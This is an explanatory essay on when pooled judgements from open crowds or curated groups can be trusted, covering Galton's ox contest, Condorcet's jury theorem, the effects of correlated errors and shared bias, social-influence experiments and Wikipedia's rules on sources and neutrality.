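# Open Crowdsourcing and Curated Oversight: When Collective Judgement Can Be Trusted

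## Open and curated ways of pooling many people's judgements

Open crowdsourcing collects contributions or judgements from anyone who chooses to take part. Curated oversight gives chosen people control over who contributes, which contributions are accepted or what is finally decided. Most working processes fall between these extremes. Encyclopaedias, software projects, prize contests and companies that train AI systems on their users' ratings all combine the two, and someone has to decide how. The result is a collective judgement, which is one answer, ranking, text or rule made from many people's contributions. Whether anyone should trust it depends on the question and on the people who answered, and much of the theory about this is older than the internet.

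### Who contributes, who judges, who sets the rules

Asking whether a process is open is usually too coarse, because the power to contribute is separate from the power to judge contributions. Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas (2009), in *Harnessing Crowds*, gathered nearly 250 examples of collective work on the web and sorted what people do in them into two tasks, creating things and deciding among them. Either task can go to a crowd, meaning anyone who wants to do it, or to a hierarchy, in which someone in authority picks the people. In Linux, the free operating system, anyone may submit a module, but Linus Torvalds and his lieutenants decide which modules go into the next release. The T-shirt company Threadless also divides the judging. Anyone may submit a design and anyone may vote, and managers then choose the winners from the designs with the most votes.

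Setting the rules is a further power, which Malone and colleagues do not treat as a separate task. Whoever sets them decides what question goes to the crowd, what counts as a valid entry, and how votes turn into a result. One of the paper's own examples shows why this power should be treated separately. Netflix offered $1 million for the first algorithm that could recommend DVDs at least 10 per cent better than the one it was using. Anyone could enter, and entries were judged against that threshold. Nearly all of Netflix's control came from writing the terms, which gave entrants no say over whether 10 per cent was the right threshold or whether better recommendations were the right goal.

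An organiser can also do the reverse, choosing the participants and setting the rules but letting a formula, rather than any expert, decide the answer. In 1968 the US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* in the North Atlantic. James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* describes how a naval officer, John Craven, picked a team of mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men and had each of them bet separately on what had gone wrong, with bottles of whisky as prizes. Craven then combined the bets using Bayes's theorem, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. The navy found the wreck 220 yards from the spot he computed, which no member of the team had named.

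Many processes are partly open and partly curated. Marketocracy, an investment site that Malone and colleagues describe, let anyone contribute and had more than 55,000 participants, but it built its portfolio by averaging the choices of the 100 most successful.

### Estimates, choices and joint works

What the crowd produces matters as much as who may join in. Sometimes the crowd estimates a fact, and then someone can check the estimate against a true value that doesn't depend on what the crowd thinks. In 2001 and 2002, for example, NASA let anyone mark craters on photographs of Mars, and according to Malone and colleagues, the averaged coordinates were as accurate as the work of expert scientists.

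A choice among values is harder to check and may have no correct answer. The mathematics of majority voting applies only if some fact, independent of the vote, makes one option correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that philosophers dispute whether moral questions have such facts, and that judgements of taste may have none. The entry also attributes much of the trouble in politics to badly defined questions. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and if half of them answer each question, the total is not an answer to either.

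Surowiecki thinks crowds can solve a wider range of problems. He includes "what would be the best place to build this new public swimming pool?" because some answers are plainly better than others. That seems only partly right. A crowd might estimate a fact well, such as how many people live within walking distance of each site, but deciding whose access should matter most is a value judgement, no matter how many people vote.

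The remaining product is a jointly made text or program. Malone and colleagues distinguish a collection, whose items stand on their own (the videos on YouTube), from a collaboration, whose contributions depend on each other (a single Wikipedia article, or Linux). Contributions to a collaboration cannot be averaged like numerical estimates. A new module may break the rest of the program, so some person or procedure has to reconcile the pieces. The results below therefore apply most directly to estimates of fact. They apply to votes on values only if the question has a correct answer, and to joint works only through the yes-or-no decisions within them, such as whether a module works.

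### The ox at Plymouth

The best-known estimate by a crowd comes from a livestock show at Plymouth in 1906. Visitors paid sixpence each to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards and discarded thirteen as defective or illegible. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analyses the other 787. The median, or middle, guess was 1,207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1 per cent. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 lb. Galton preferred the median to the mean because he treated each guess as a vote, and a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

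Galton's numbers were slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the true weight 1,197 lb. The mean of the guesses, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197 lb. Surowiecki uses the mean and the uncorrected weight, so in his version the crowd misses by one pound.

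It is less clear who made up this crowd. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the competitors were experts, not a sample of the public. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some guesses were wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this and suggested that future cards include a line for occupation. The contest is therefore decent evidence that a mixed group with an unknown share of butchers and farmers can judge something many of them handle for a living. However, it involved only one ox, and it is little evidence of how well people who know nothing about cattle would judge.

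### When a majority is right

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how often a majority vote will be correct. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, restate his result with its assumptions in the open:

- There are exactly two options, one of them correct, and before the vote the odds between them are even.
- Every voter picks the correct option with the same probability, p.
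- The votes are independent: learning that one person voted correctly does not change the chance that another did.
- The group adopts whichever option gets more than half of the votes.

For an odd number of voters N, the probability P that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(N, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N.

Here h is the number of voters who get it right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways of choosing which h voters those are. The rest of each term is the chance of any one such pattern, and the sum covers every case in which the right voters outnumber the wrong ones. Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, already a little better than any one of them. Larger groups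 gain much more:

| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

The reason is the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to p, so if p is above one half, the majority is almost always right. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, and 101 voters who are each slightly less accurate than a coin flip will choose wrongly about five times in six. Anyone who puts a question to a vote therefore needs a reason from outside the vote to think that these voters are more accurate than a coin flip on this question. A lopsided result doesn't provide that reason, because a large crowd of slightly misinformed people also produces one.

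Real voters differ in skill, but this matters little in very large groups. Grofman and colleagues report that the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as the voters' *average* probability of being right is above one half. In small groups, the majority can do worse than the average voter. In one of their examples, one voter is always right and two are each right 28 per cent of the time. The average is 52 per cent, but the majority is right only 48 per cent of the time, because the two weak voters outvote the strong one whenever they both err.

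The result can be extended to more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Christian List and Robert Goodin in which the option with the most votes wins, and each voter need only be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. If 40 per cent of a crowd choose the right answer out of four and the others split evenly, the right answer gets twice as many votes as any other, even though most people got it wrong. This may be part of why studio audiences did so well on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. Surowiecki reports that they picked the right answer 91 per cent of the time, against almost 65 per cent for the clever friends whom contestants telephoned. He concedes that the two groups did not always face the same questions, so the comparison is loose.

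Independence is the assumption that real crowds break most easily, because people who have read the same misleading report will make the same mistake. Partly for this reason, the encyclopedia entry rejects the idea that a huge crowd is infallible, though it keeps the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

### What averaging guarantees

For numerical guesses there is a separate result, and it needs no assumptions about the crowd at all. Write T for the true value, x for a person's guess and c for the mean of all the guesses. Then

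(c − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − c)².

The squared error of a crowd's mean guess equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses, which measures how widely they spread around their mean. If x is one person's guess, c is the crowd's mean guess and T is the true value, then each person's error, x − T, equals (x − c) + (c − T). Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives the result, because deviations from the mean add up to zero and so the cross term vanishes. Scott Page, who studies diversity in groups, presented this identity as the "diversity prediction theorem".

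Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their mean is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 10² = 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 966.7. The guesses lie 30, 10 and 40 away from their mean, which gives a variance of 866.7. Subtracting this variance from the average individual squared error gives the crowd's squared error, 966.7 − 866.7 = 100.

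Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the crowd's mean can never exceed the average squared error of its members. This guarantee is rather weak because it compares the crowd only with its average member, and the person who guessed 100 still beat the crowd. It also holds when the crowd is badly wrong. If 100 is added to every guess, the three people say 180, 200 and 250 while the truth stays at 100. The variance is still 866.7, but the average individual squared error is now 12,966.7. The difference, 12,100, is the crowd's squared error, so the crowd is off by 110. Since the identity holds for inaccurate crowds too, it doesn't prove that diverse crowds are accurate.

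Accuracy requires a further assumption about the world. The average of many guesses approaches the truth if the guesses are independent, come from the same distribution and are *correct on average*, with no shared bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls this last condition suspicious, and it does assume most of what one would like to prove. At Plymouth it happened to hold. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, and on Wallis's corrected figures the crowd's error was zero, so the average individual squared error equalled the variance, at about 3,830. People typically missed by some tens of pounds, and their misses offset each other. The identity describes this result, but explaining it requires looking at what the competitors knew about oxen.

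### Surowiecki's conditions, and good faith

Surowiecki expects a crowd to be wise when it meets four conditions. The first is diversity of opinion, which means that each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts. The second is independence, which means that people do not take their opinions from those around them. The third is decentralisation, which means that people can specialise and draw on local knowledge. The fourth is aggregation, a mechanism for turning private judgements into a collective decision. He argues that a group that meets all four is likely to be accurate because individual errors will cancel.

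This checklist is useful, and it does not favour open groups over curated ones. Craven's hand-picked team arguably met every condition, while an open forum where everyone reads the earlier replies before answering would not meet the independence condition. But the list leaves out competence. A group of 101 diverse, independent, well-organised voters could meet every condition even if each voter were right only 45 per cent of the time, and the table above shows that the majority in such a group is usually wrong.

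The standard models also assume that voters share the aim of a correct group decision, but even voters with that aim may not vote honestly. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a juror, one of nine, who believes the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight split evenly, which would mean that four competent colleagues believe he is innocent, so perhaps she should vote for innocence too. If everyone reasons like this, the jury acquits a defendant whom every member thinks guilty. According to the entry, probably few real voters are this strategic, partly because people care about voting sincerely for its own sake.

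None of the theorems here allows for a voter who wants the wrong answer to win. Galton saw that he had been lucky to avoid such voters. His competitors had no cause to promote, and no speeches had swayed them. He thought the sixpenny fee "deterred practical joking" and the hope of a prize led each of them to do his best.

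## Deciding whether an open crowd can answer the question

At Plymouth, a butcher's scale gave the correct answer. Most people who consider asking an open crowd have no such measurement available, so they must judge beforehand how far to trust the crowd's answer. That depends on whether anyone can check the answer, whether typical participants know something about the subject, whether their errors are independent, and whether they share a bias. An organiser can learn a good deal about all four in advance, mostly by testing the crowd on similar questions with known answers.

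### Trying the crowd on known answers

*Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017), a review of ways to pool opinions, gives the example of a doctor who judges 100 images of moles after tissue tests have already settled which ones are cancerous. Her score estimates how often she will be right about new patients. A crowd can be tested the same way, and numerical questions also show whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low. In a study the review describes, Whalen and Yeung asked people to forecast how much money various films would take, and the crowd's averages were systematically too low. Working out how far to adjust them upwards required some films whose takings were already known, and the adjustment considerably improved accuracy on other films.

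A trial also shows whether ordinary participants know enough. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, from dog breeds to the Academy Awards, to 1,707 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple choice. When people answered alone, the most popular option was correct 72 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. On a typical question, the crowd ranked above 60 per cent of individuals for multiple choice and 66 per cent for numerical questions. Across all twenty questions on a subject, it ranked above roughly 86 per cent, because even good individuals answered some questions badly.

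Those figures come from questions that an ordinary person had some chance of answering. The researchers tried to avoid subjects in which nobody could develop expertise or everyone already had it, so the results don't show that a crowd can answer whatever it is asked.

Whether a crowd does better than its best members can depend on the subject. When people estimated the populations of countries, the same respondents consistently did well, and the crowd could not beat them. When they estimated the retail prices of products, hardly anyone was reliably better than the rest, and the crowd outperformed nearly everybody over the full set. If a trial identifies people who are consistently good, the organiser should probably ask them instead of the crowd.

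### What correlated errors cost

Suppose that n people each make an estimate, that their errors have standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error says nothing about another's (at least on average), and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of the mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, so

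variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. For 1,000 estimates with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the mean is 100 × (0.2 + 0.8/1,000) = 20.08. The typical error is the square root of this, about 4.5. If the errors were independent, the typical error would be 0.32.

| Number of people | Typical error of the mean, independent | Typical error of the mean, correlation 0.2 |
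|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 5.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 4.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 4.47 |

Recruiting 990 more people after the first ten barely helps. The number of independent people who would do equally well is s² divided by the variance of the mean, which gives n/(1 + (n − 1)r). For the thousand correlated estimates, that is 1,000/200.8, or about five people. No crowd with this correlation can be worth more than 1/r, which is also five. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for sources with dependent errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a committee of a thousand worth only about ten independent voters (*Odds Law*, 2026).

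Worse, the answers make the crowd look more accurate than it is. Correlated estimates fall closer together than independent ones, so the thousand estimates would show a spread of about 8.9 instead of 10. An organiser who assumed independence would divide 8.9 by the square root of 1,000 and report a margin of error of 0.28, when the real one is about sixteen times as large.

Known answers also make it possible to measure whether people tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures this for ten AI models that judge which of two answers is better. On 1,133 pairs with a known correct choice, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.206, so the ten together supplied as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Choosing models from different families did not eliminate the shared errors. The same method works for people,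 although their correlation may be different.

Majority votes have a similar problem. Suppose each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right on nine questions out of ten, but on the tenth a misleading news story cuts everyone's chance to 40 per cent. The average is 67 per cent, and a huge group of independent voters with that chance on every question would almost never be wrong. This group will be wrong about one time in ten, no matter how many people join. *Odds Law* proves that if shared circumstances can push the whole group below chance, there is a floor under its error rate. This is one way to understand the tension between voters' independence and their competence that Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2016) describe in the working paper *Jury Theorems*. Among people who have all read the story, errors may well be independent again, but they are no longer competent on that question.

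### Letting people see each other's answers

Errors can become correlated simply because people see what others have said. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), with 144 students in Zurich split into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat alone at a computer and gave five estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. Between rounds, the students saw their group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money for estimates within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer ones, but none for agreeing with each other.

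The students' estimates still converged sharply and the students grew more confident, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The range of estimates also became a worse guide to the truth for an outsider. When the twelve estimates were put in order, the truth lay about one place further from the middle than it did when students saw none of the others' estimates.

Collective error fell slightly in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, although Simoiu and colleagues summarise the experiment as a case in which people converged on worse answers. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall to the way they gave feedback. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses inflated the average shown on their screens, so seeing it moved their guesses up towards the truth. The harm was false confidence, which matters a great deal to anyone who uses agreement as a sign of reliability.

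Simoiu and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence of lost accuracy. They randomly assigned respondents to answer alone or to see the current consensus, the three most recent answers, or three answers from highly confident people. Showing the consensus lowered the share of correct multiple-choice answers from 72 to 67 per cent. The results for numerical questions are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The crowd's rank among people answering alone fell from the 66th percentile to the 63rd, but its average relative error also fell, from 22 to 19 per cent. Showing recent or confident answers made no statistically significant difference.

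The damage seems to come from inaccurate early answers. The first three respondents to each question never saw anyone else's answer, so chance determined whether a question started well. When later respondents saw the consensus, the crowd did not recover from an inaccurate start, but it did in the other conditions.

Seeing other people's estimates doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) reports that accuracy improved by similar amounts whether people saw all the available estimates or only an average. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 participants and finds that the effect depends jointly on how the first estimates are distributed and how far a few people dominate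 the flow of information. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) notes that if the first estimates are biased, people who learn the common values cluster more tightly around the wrong one.

An organiser rarely knows the starting distribution, so the cautious policy is to hide the running total until people have answered. This has little downside unless visitors came mainly to see the total.

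### Bias that the whole crowd shares

Independence does nothing about a bias that everyone has. Write b for the average amount by which people miss in a particular direction. The expected squared error of the mean is then

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n),

and b² does not depend on n at all. If people tend to guess 5 too low, the average of a thousand independent guesses will be about 5 too low, and so will the average of a million. On a single question, bias and correlated error can look identical. Bias, however, recurs in the same direction from question to question, and that is why Whalen and Yeung's forecasts could be corrected.

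The Zurich students had such a bias before they saw anyone else's answers. Their median first guess was too low on all six questions, by between 14 and 61 per cent on five of them.

Betting on American football shows how persistent a shared bias can be. Bookmakers set a point spread, and a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than that margin. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, had fans wager over $20,000 during a season, using spreads that the researchers had altered to make underdogs the better bet. According to a University of Chicago press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans picked favourites 89 per cent of the time, and still did so 83 per cent of the time when warned that the spreads had been increased. The bias grew over the season despite feedback.

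Changing the question did work. When fans estimated the point difference between the two teams, their predictions were unbiased and did better against the spread. Simmons and colleagues think that choosing a side tempts people to follow their sense that the favourite will win, even when they know the favourite will usually fail to beat the spread. Piloting two versions of a question before opening it seems well worth doing, particularly if one asks people to pick a side and the other asks for a number.

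In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and found that even among these professionals, the average forecast had only a moderate advantage over individual ones. By contrast, artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members in practically every forecast. In the real data, more diverse forecasts went with larger crowd errors, perhaps because hard questions both spread people's estimates and mislead them. Reia and Fontanari suspect that crowds owe their reputation to selective attention, since people retell the successes. Simoiu and colleagues' results across a broad sample of questions fit a milder version of that view, in which crowds do better than most individuals but usually not by a remarkable margin.

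### Better than whom?

By contrast, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2014) conclude in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that crowd wisdom is "highly robust", even when judgements are biased and correlated. They call a crowd wise if a linear combination of its members' judgements, such as the mean, is expected to be closer to the truth than a randomly chosen member's judgement.

This definition removes most of the apparent conflict. In the simple case above, where everyone has the same bias b, one person picked at random has an expected squared error of b² + s². Subtracting the crowd's expected squared error leaves an advantage of

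s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/n).

As in the averaging identity, the shared bias cancels out of the comparison between the crowd and a random member, so the crowd's advantage is positive for any group of two or more unless the errors are perfectly correlated. Suppose b is 20 and, as before, the standard deviation is 10, the correlation is 0.2 and the crowd has a thousand people. A random member's typical error is then 22.4 and the crowd's is 20.5. The crowd is wise by the definition but still off by about 20. Davis-Stober and colleagues found this pattern when they re-analysed the football data, where the crowd was biased and inaccurate but better than an individual. Simmons and colleagues were asking whether the crowd's bets were any good, not whether a typical bettor would have done better alone.

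An organiser needs to know both how close the crowd gets to the truth and how it compares with its individual members. If the answer has to be within 5 of the truth, a crowd that is off by 20 is useless, even if its members are much worse. If some answer is needed anyway and the alternative is to ask one person, the average is usually the safer choice. The definition compares the crowd with a randomly chosen member, but members need not have equal odds of being chosen, so it also covers attempts to pick someone good. According to Davis-Stober and colleagues, one would have to pick a highly skilled judge almost every time to expect to beat a simple average. That is hard for a curator who relies on reputation, but easier where trial questions have already identified the people who consistently do well, as they could for the populations of countries.

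They also find that a crowd gains most when its members' errors differ systematically, not when they are independent. If half the people tend to guess 20 too high and the other half 20 too low, the average is about right. Recruiting people who are likely to err in opposite directions can therefore help more than recruiting many people of the same kind.

Whether a crowd's average beats a random member's guess also depends on how one measures error. In Lorenz and colleagues' data, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3 per cent of cases, because a few huge guesses raised it. Averaging can also fail when a near miss is as bad as a wild one, a problem that *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* discusses at length. For example, if half a crowd thinks a ship sank in one bay and half thinks it sank in the next,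 the average location is on the headland between them.

### Questions with no answer key

All of these results compare the crowd's answer with a true value. If a city asks its residents whether to close the main street to cars, there may be no objectively correct option. In a chapter on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of a correct option the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Without one, a voter's probability of choosing correctly is undefined, and so is the crowd's error. People who believe that moral questions have true answers can still apply the theorems, but they have no known correct answers to check votes against, so they can't show that voters do better than a coin flip.

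A pooled answer to a question of value can still be worth having, even if pooling doesn't establish what is true. For instance, majority voting may be a sensible way to settle a conflict of interests.

The most modest claim is that the answer represents what some population thinks. This is a factual claim whose true value is the population's actual opinion, so the arithmetic of bias applies to it. Suppose that half the city's residents want to close the street, but supporters are twice as likely to respond to an open consultation. Two-thirds of the responses will then be in favour, whether a thousand people respond or a hundred thousand. A much smaller random sample, if most of the people in it answer, will be closer to what residents think, though it won't show whether they are right.

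A result is acceptable to people if they can live with it, even if they preferred something else. A plan that 55 per cent want and 45 per cent find intolerable wins a majority vote, even though 85 per cent might tolerate a compromise that is hardly anyone's favourite. Counting favourites doesn't show which options people could accept, so the organiser has to ask them. A high acceptance rate is a good reason to expect compliance and perhaps a reason to call the decision fair, but everyone may have accepted a bad plan.

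An organiser may also hope to claim considered agreement, meaning that people heard the relevant facts and each other's reasons and then agreed. The advice to keep participants apart does not apply here, because exchanging reasons is part of what makes the agreement valuable. But the Zurich students converged and grew more confident after seeing only numbers. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is even stronger for opinions with no correct answer. In an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, which Simoiu and colleagues describe, over 14,000 people could download up to 48 unfamiliar songs, and stronger social influence made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. So convergence alone is weak evidence that people considered the facts or each other's reasons. It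 would help to know what reasons people heard, whether they can state the case against their own view, and whether separate groups discussing the same question reach the same conclusion.

Many practical questions mix fact and value, including where to site Surowiecki's swimming pool and those that arise when an AI company asks the public to help write its system's rules. An organiser can put the factual and value parts to different people. Whoever does well on similar questions, whether a crowd or three traffic engineers, should estimate how much traffic the closure would push onto neighbouring streets. The residents should decide how much extra traffic a quieter centre justifies, and they will judge this better if they have seen the estimate.

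## Giving participants a common goal and common standards

Once an organiser has chosen a question and a crowd, participants still need to know what makes a good contribution. This was easy at Plymouth, where everyone understood what it meant to guess a weight. It is harder for an encyclopaedia, because one volunteer may think a good edit adds detail, another that it removes clutter, and another that it corrects an injustice. They can all work hard for years while undoing each other's edits.

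A common ethos is a purpose and a set of rules of conduct that participants accept as their own, whatever their opinions. If everyone agrees that the aim is a neutral summary of published knowledge, a newcomer can see that adding a citation improves the work and adding an insult does not. Two strangers can settle an argument by appealing to a rule they both accept, without first deciding which of them knows more. Shared rules also make misconduct easier to recognise. On a forum with no rule against recruiting supporters, forty friends who turn up to support one side may look like popular opinion. If there is such a rule, other participants can object to the recruiting without having to prove that the forty are wrong.

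### A goal specific enough to share

Some of the evidence that a specific goal helps comes from projects that failed. In an essay on Wikipedia's volunteers, Robert Fernandez describes Benjamin Mako Hill's doctoral dissertation, which compared Wikipedia with seven other early web encyclopaedias. Hill credited Wikipedia's success to a familiar goal, a low barrier to contributing, and contributors' weak sense of ownership over their writing. None of the other seven had more than two of these features.

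Fernandez had been an editor at one of the seven, Everything2, which let contributors choose nearly any topic, format and style. This confused many of them, and they kept arguing about what the site was for. One of the longest disputes was over the merits of a tone poem about the Butterfinger McFlurry, a McDonald's dessert. It would have been hard to settle because the members had never agreed whether they were making an encyclopaedia, where the poem had no place, or a literary magazine, where it might have belonged. Wikipedia's slogan, "the encyclopedia anyone can edit", left much less room for that argument.

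The two sites also rewarded people differently. Everything2 put the author's name at the top of each piece and awarded points for other users' votes. Wikipedia records who made each edit, but few readers check. Hill thought Wikipedia's less visible authorship made people more willing to improve each other's text. The sites differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much of Everything2's decline came from its vague goal, and comparing eight projects, only one of which succeeded, can't really separate the causes.

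### From a clash of opinions to a question people can check

Wikipedia's article on Zionism, the movement for a Jewish state, contains the claim that Zionists sought a state with "as few Palestinian Arabs as possible". The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, objects to this wording. According to *Biased Wikipedia edits on Israel, Oct. 7 remain on site* (Stub, 2026), the ADL notes that Wikipedia's own editors have flagged it as disputed. If one editor deletes the phrase as a slander and another restores it as plain history, arguing about Zionism itself will probably not settle their dispute.

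The rule on sources changes what editors argue about. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, explains in the Techdirt essay *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) that editors have to be willing to cite a reliable source for nearly every sentence. Anyone who wants to keep the phrase must therefore produce publications that support it. The question changes from "Did Zionists want this?" to "Have reliable historians written that Zionists wanted this?", which anyone with access to a good library can check.

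Editors must also decide which sources are reliable, and the answer can vary by subject. *The ADL says Wikipedia contains antisemitic bias* (Duffy, 2025) reports that in 2024 editors rated the ADL "generally unreliable" on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, because it is both an advocate and a research body, but "generally reliable" on other topics. JNS's *Wikipedia deems ADL ‘unreliable’ due to Israel advocacy* describes some of the debate. An editor called Loki argued that the ADL often acts as a pro-Israel lobby, and that this makes it less accurate about people who disagree with it on Israel. The few editors who opposed the rating answered that nobody had shown that the ADL's advocacy had led it to make false claims. Someone could partly check whether it had by counting the errors in a sample of the ADL's past factual statements about the conflict.

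Suppose both editors find good sources. Under the "due weight" policy, part of Wikipedia's rule on neutrality, editors give each view prominence in proportion to its standing in the reliable literature. They then have to ask whether historians generally describe the whole movement this way. If so, the article can state the claim plainly. If only some historians say it, about certain leaders in certain years, editors should probably attribute the claim to those historians or move it out of the introduction. Gustafson adds that the policy leads people to look for more and better sources whenever someone disputes a statement, and that this usually makes the article stronger.

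If the two still disagree, they open a public discussion, where other editors can help them seek consensus. Consensus depends on how well people argue from the rules as well as on how many support each side. If the discussion fails, they can go through Wikipedia's dispute-resolution forums one step at a time. In the real dispute over the Zionism article, a one-year freeze on discussing the wording began in February 2025. According to ynet's *טבח ה-7 באוקטובר, חמאס ומשפחת ביבס* (2026), the freeze has ended and the central wording has survived.

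These steps still require a lot of judgement. Editors with strong views about Israel will tend to disagree in predictable directions about which histories are best. But this disagreement is narrower than their original one, and somebody with no opinion about Zionism can help to resolve it. A more basic limit is that the rules produce a summary of what reliable publications say, so the article will repeat any mistake those publications share.

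Consensus also favours people with time to spare. Fernandez describes Bryan Henderson, an editor who devotes himself to removing "comprised of" from every Wikipedia article because he considers it ungrammatical. For anyone who disagrees with him, it is sensible to give up, which lets him win. That hardly matters for grammar, but Fernandez says that political ideologues, ethnic nationalists and conspiracy theorists often win arguments the same way.

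### Agreeing on method while disagreeing about politics

People can agree on a method and still hold different opinions. Common standards therefore need not make a crowd think alike, which would remove much of the benefit of averaging its judgements. The experts whom John Craven asked about the lost submarine all accepted the same terms for their bets but had different theories about what had gone wrong. He could combine their theories only because everyone had expressed them in the same form. A Republican and a Democrat who edit Wikipedia can likewise agree that a claim needs a reliable source, and it is useful that they will look for different ones.

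The best-known evidence comes from *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues. They inferred the politics of Wikipedia editors from how much each had contributed to conservative and liberal articles, then compared each article's quality with the political mix of its editors. Articles by politically mixed teams tended to be better than those by one-sided or moderate teams. The effect was clearest for political subjects, but it also appeared in articles on social issues and science. On the discussion pages, mixed teams had longer, more substantive debates and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often.

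That last finding fits the idea that common rules make disagreement productive, but the study is observational and doesn't prove it. Subjects that attract editors from both parties may also attract more careful work for other reasons, and statistical controls can't fully rule this out. The quality ratings also reflect Wikipedia's own standards, so they wouldn't reveal a bias in those standards.

Method and opinion can overlap. If the list of acceptable sources leans one way, editors of every political view will make errors in that direction. Recruiting more editors, or more diverse ones, won't remove this bias as long as they must all use the same list. Anyone who sets a common method should test it for bias as carefully as they would test the crowd.

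Rules can also affect who stays in a community. Sverrir Steinsson's *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023) traces how the English Wikipedia went from lending some credence to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories to firmly rejecting them. Some editors took the ambiguous neutrality rule to mean treating competing sides evenly, and others took it to mean following mainstream expert opinion. In Steinsson's account, the second group won important early disputes over how to read the rule. Their opponents then lost further disputes and many left or were driven out, which made later disputes easier for the second group to win.

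This was clearly an improvement for readers who want to know whether a cancer cure works. But if the early disputes had gone differently, the same mechanism might have led the editors who insisted on mainstream science to leave instead, and those who remained would have felt just as sure that they were applying the neutrality rule correctly.

### Paying for accuracy without encouraging imitation

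Wikipedia's volunteers mostly work for nothing, but many organisers can offer money or prizes, which also affect whether people pursue a common goal. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) explores this with a computer model. In the simplest version, the world has five features, each equally likely to be plus or minus, and the outcome is good if most of them are plus. Each of 101 simulated people predicts the outcome, usually from a single feature because looking at more costs too much, and the majority's prediction becomes the group's.

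Someone who watches one feature will be right 68.75 per cent of the time. Whether a group does better depends on how its members spread their attention. If about twenty people watch each feature, the majority is always right, because whichever three features agree have at least sixty people watching them. But if 51 people all watch the same feature, their votes decide every outcome and the group is right no more often than one person.

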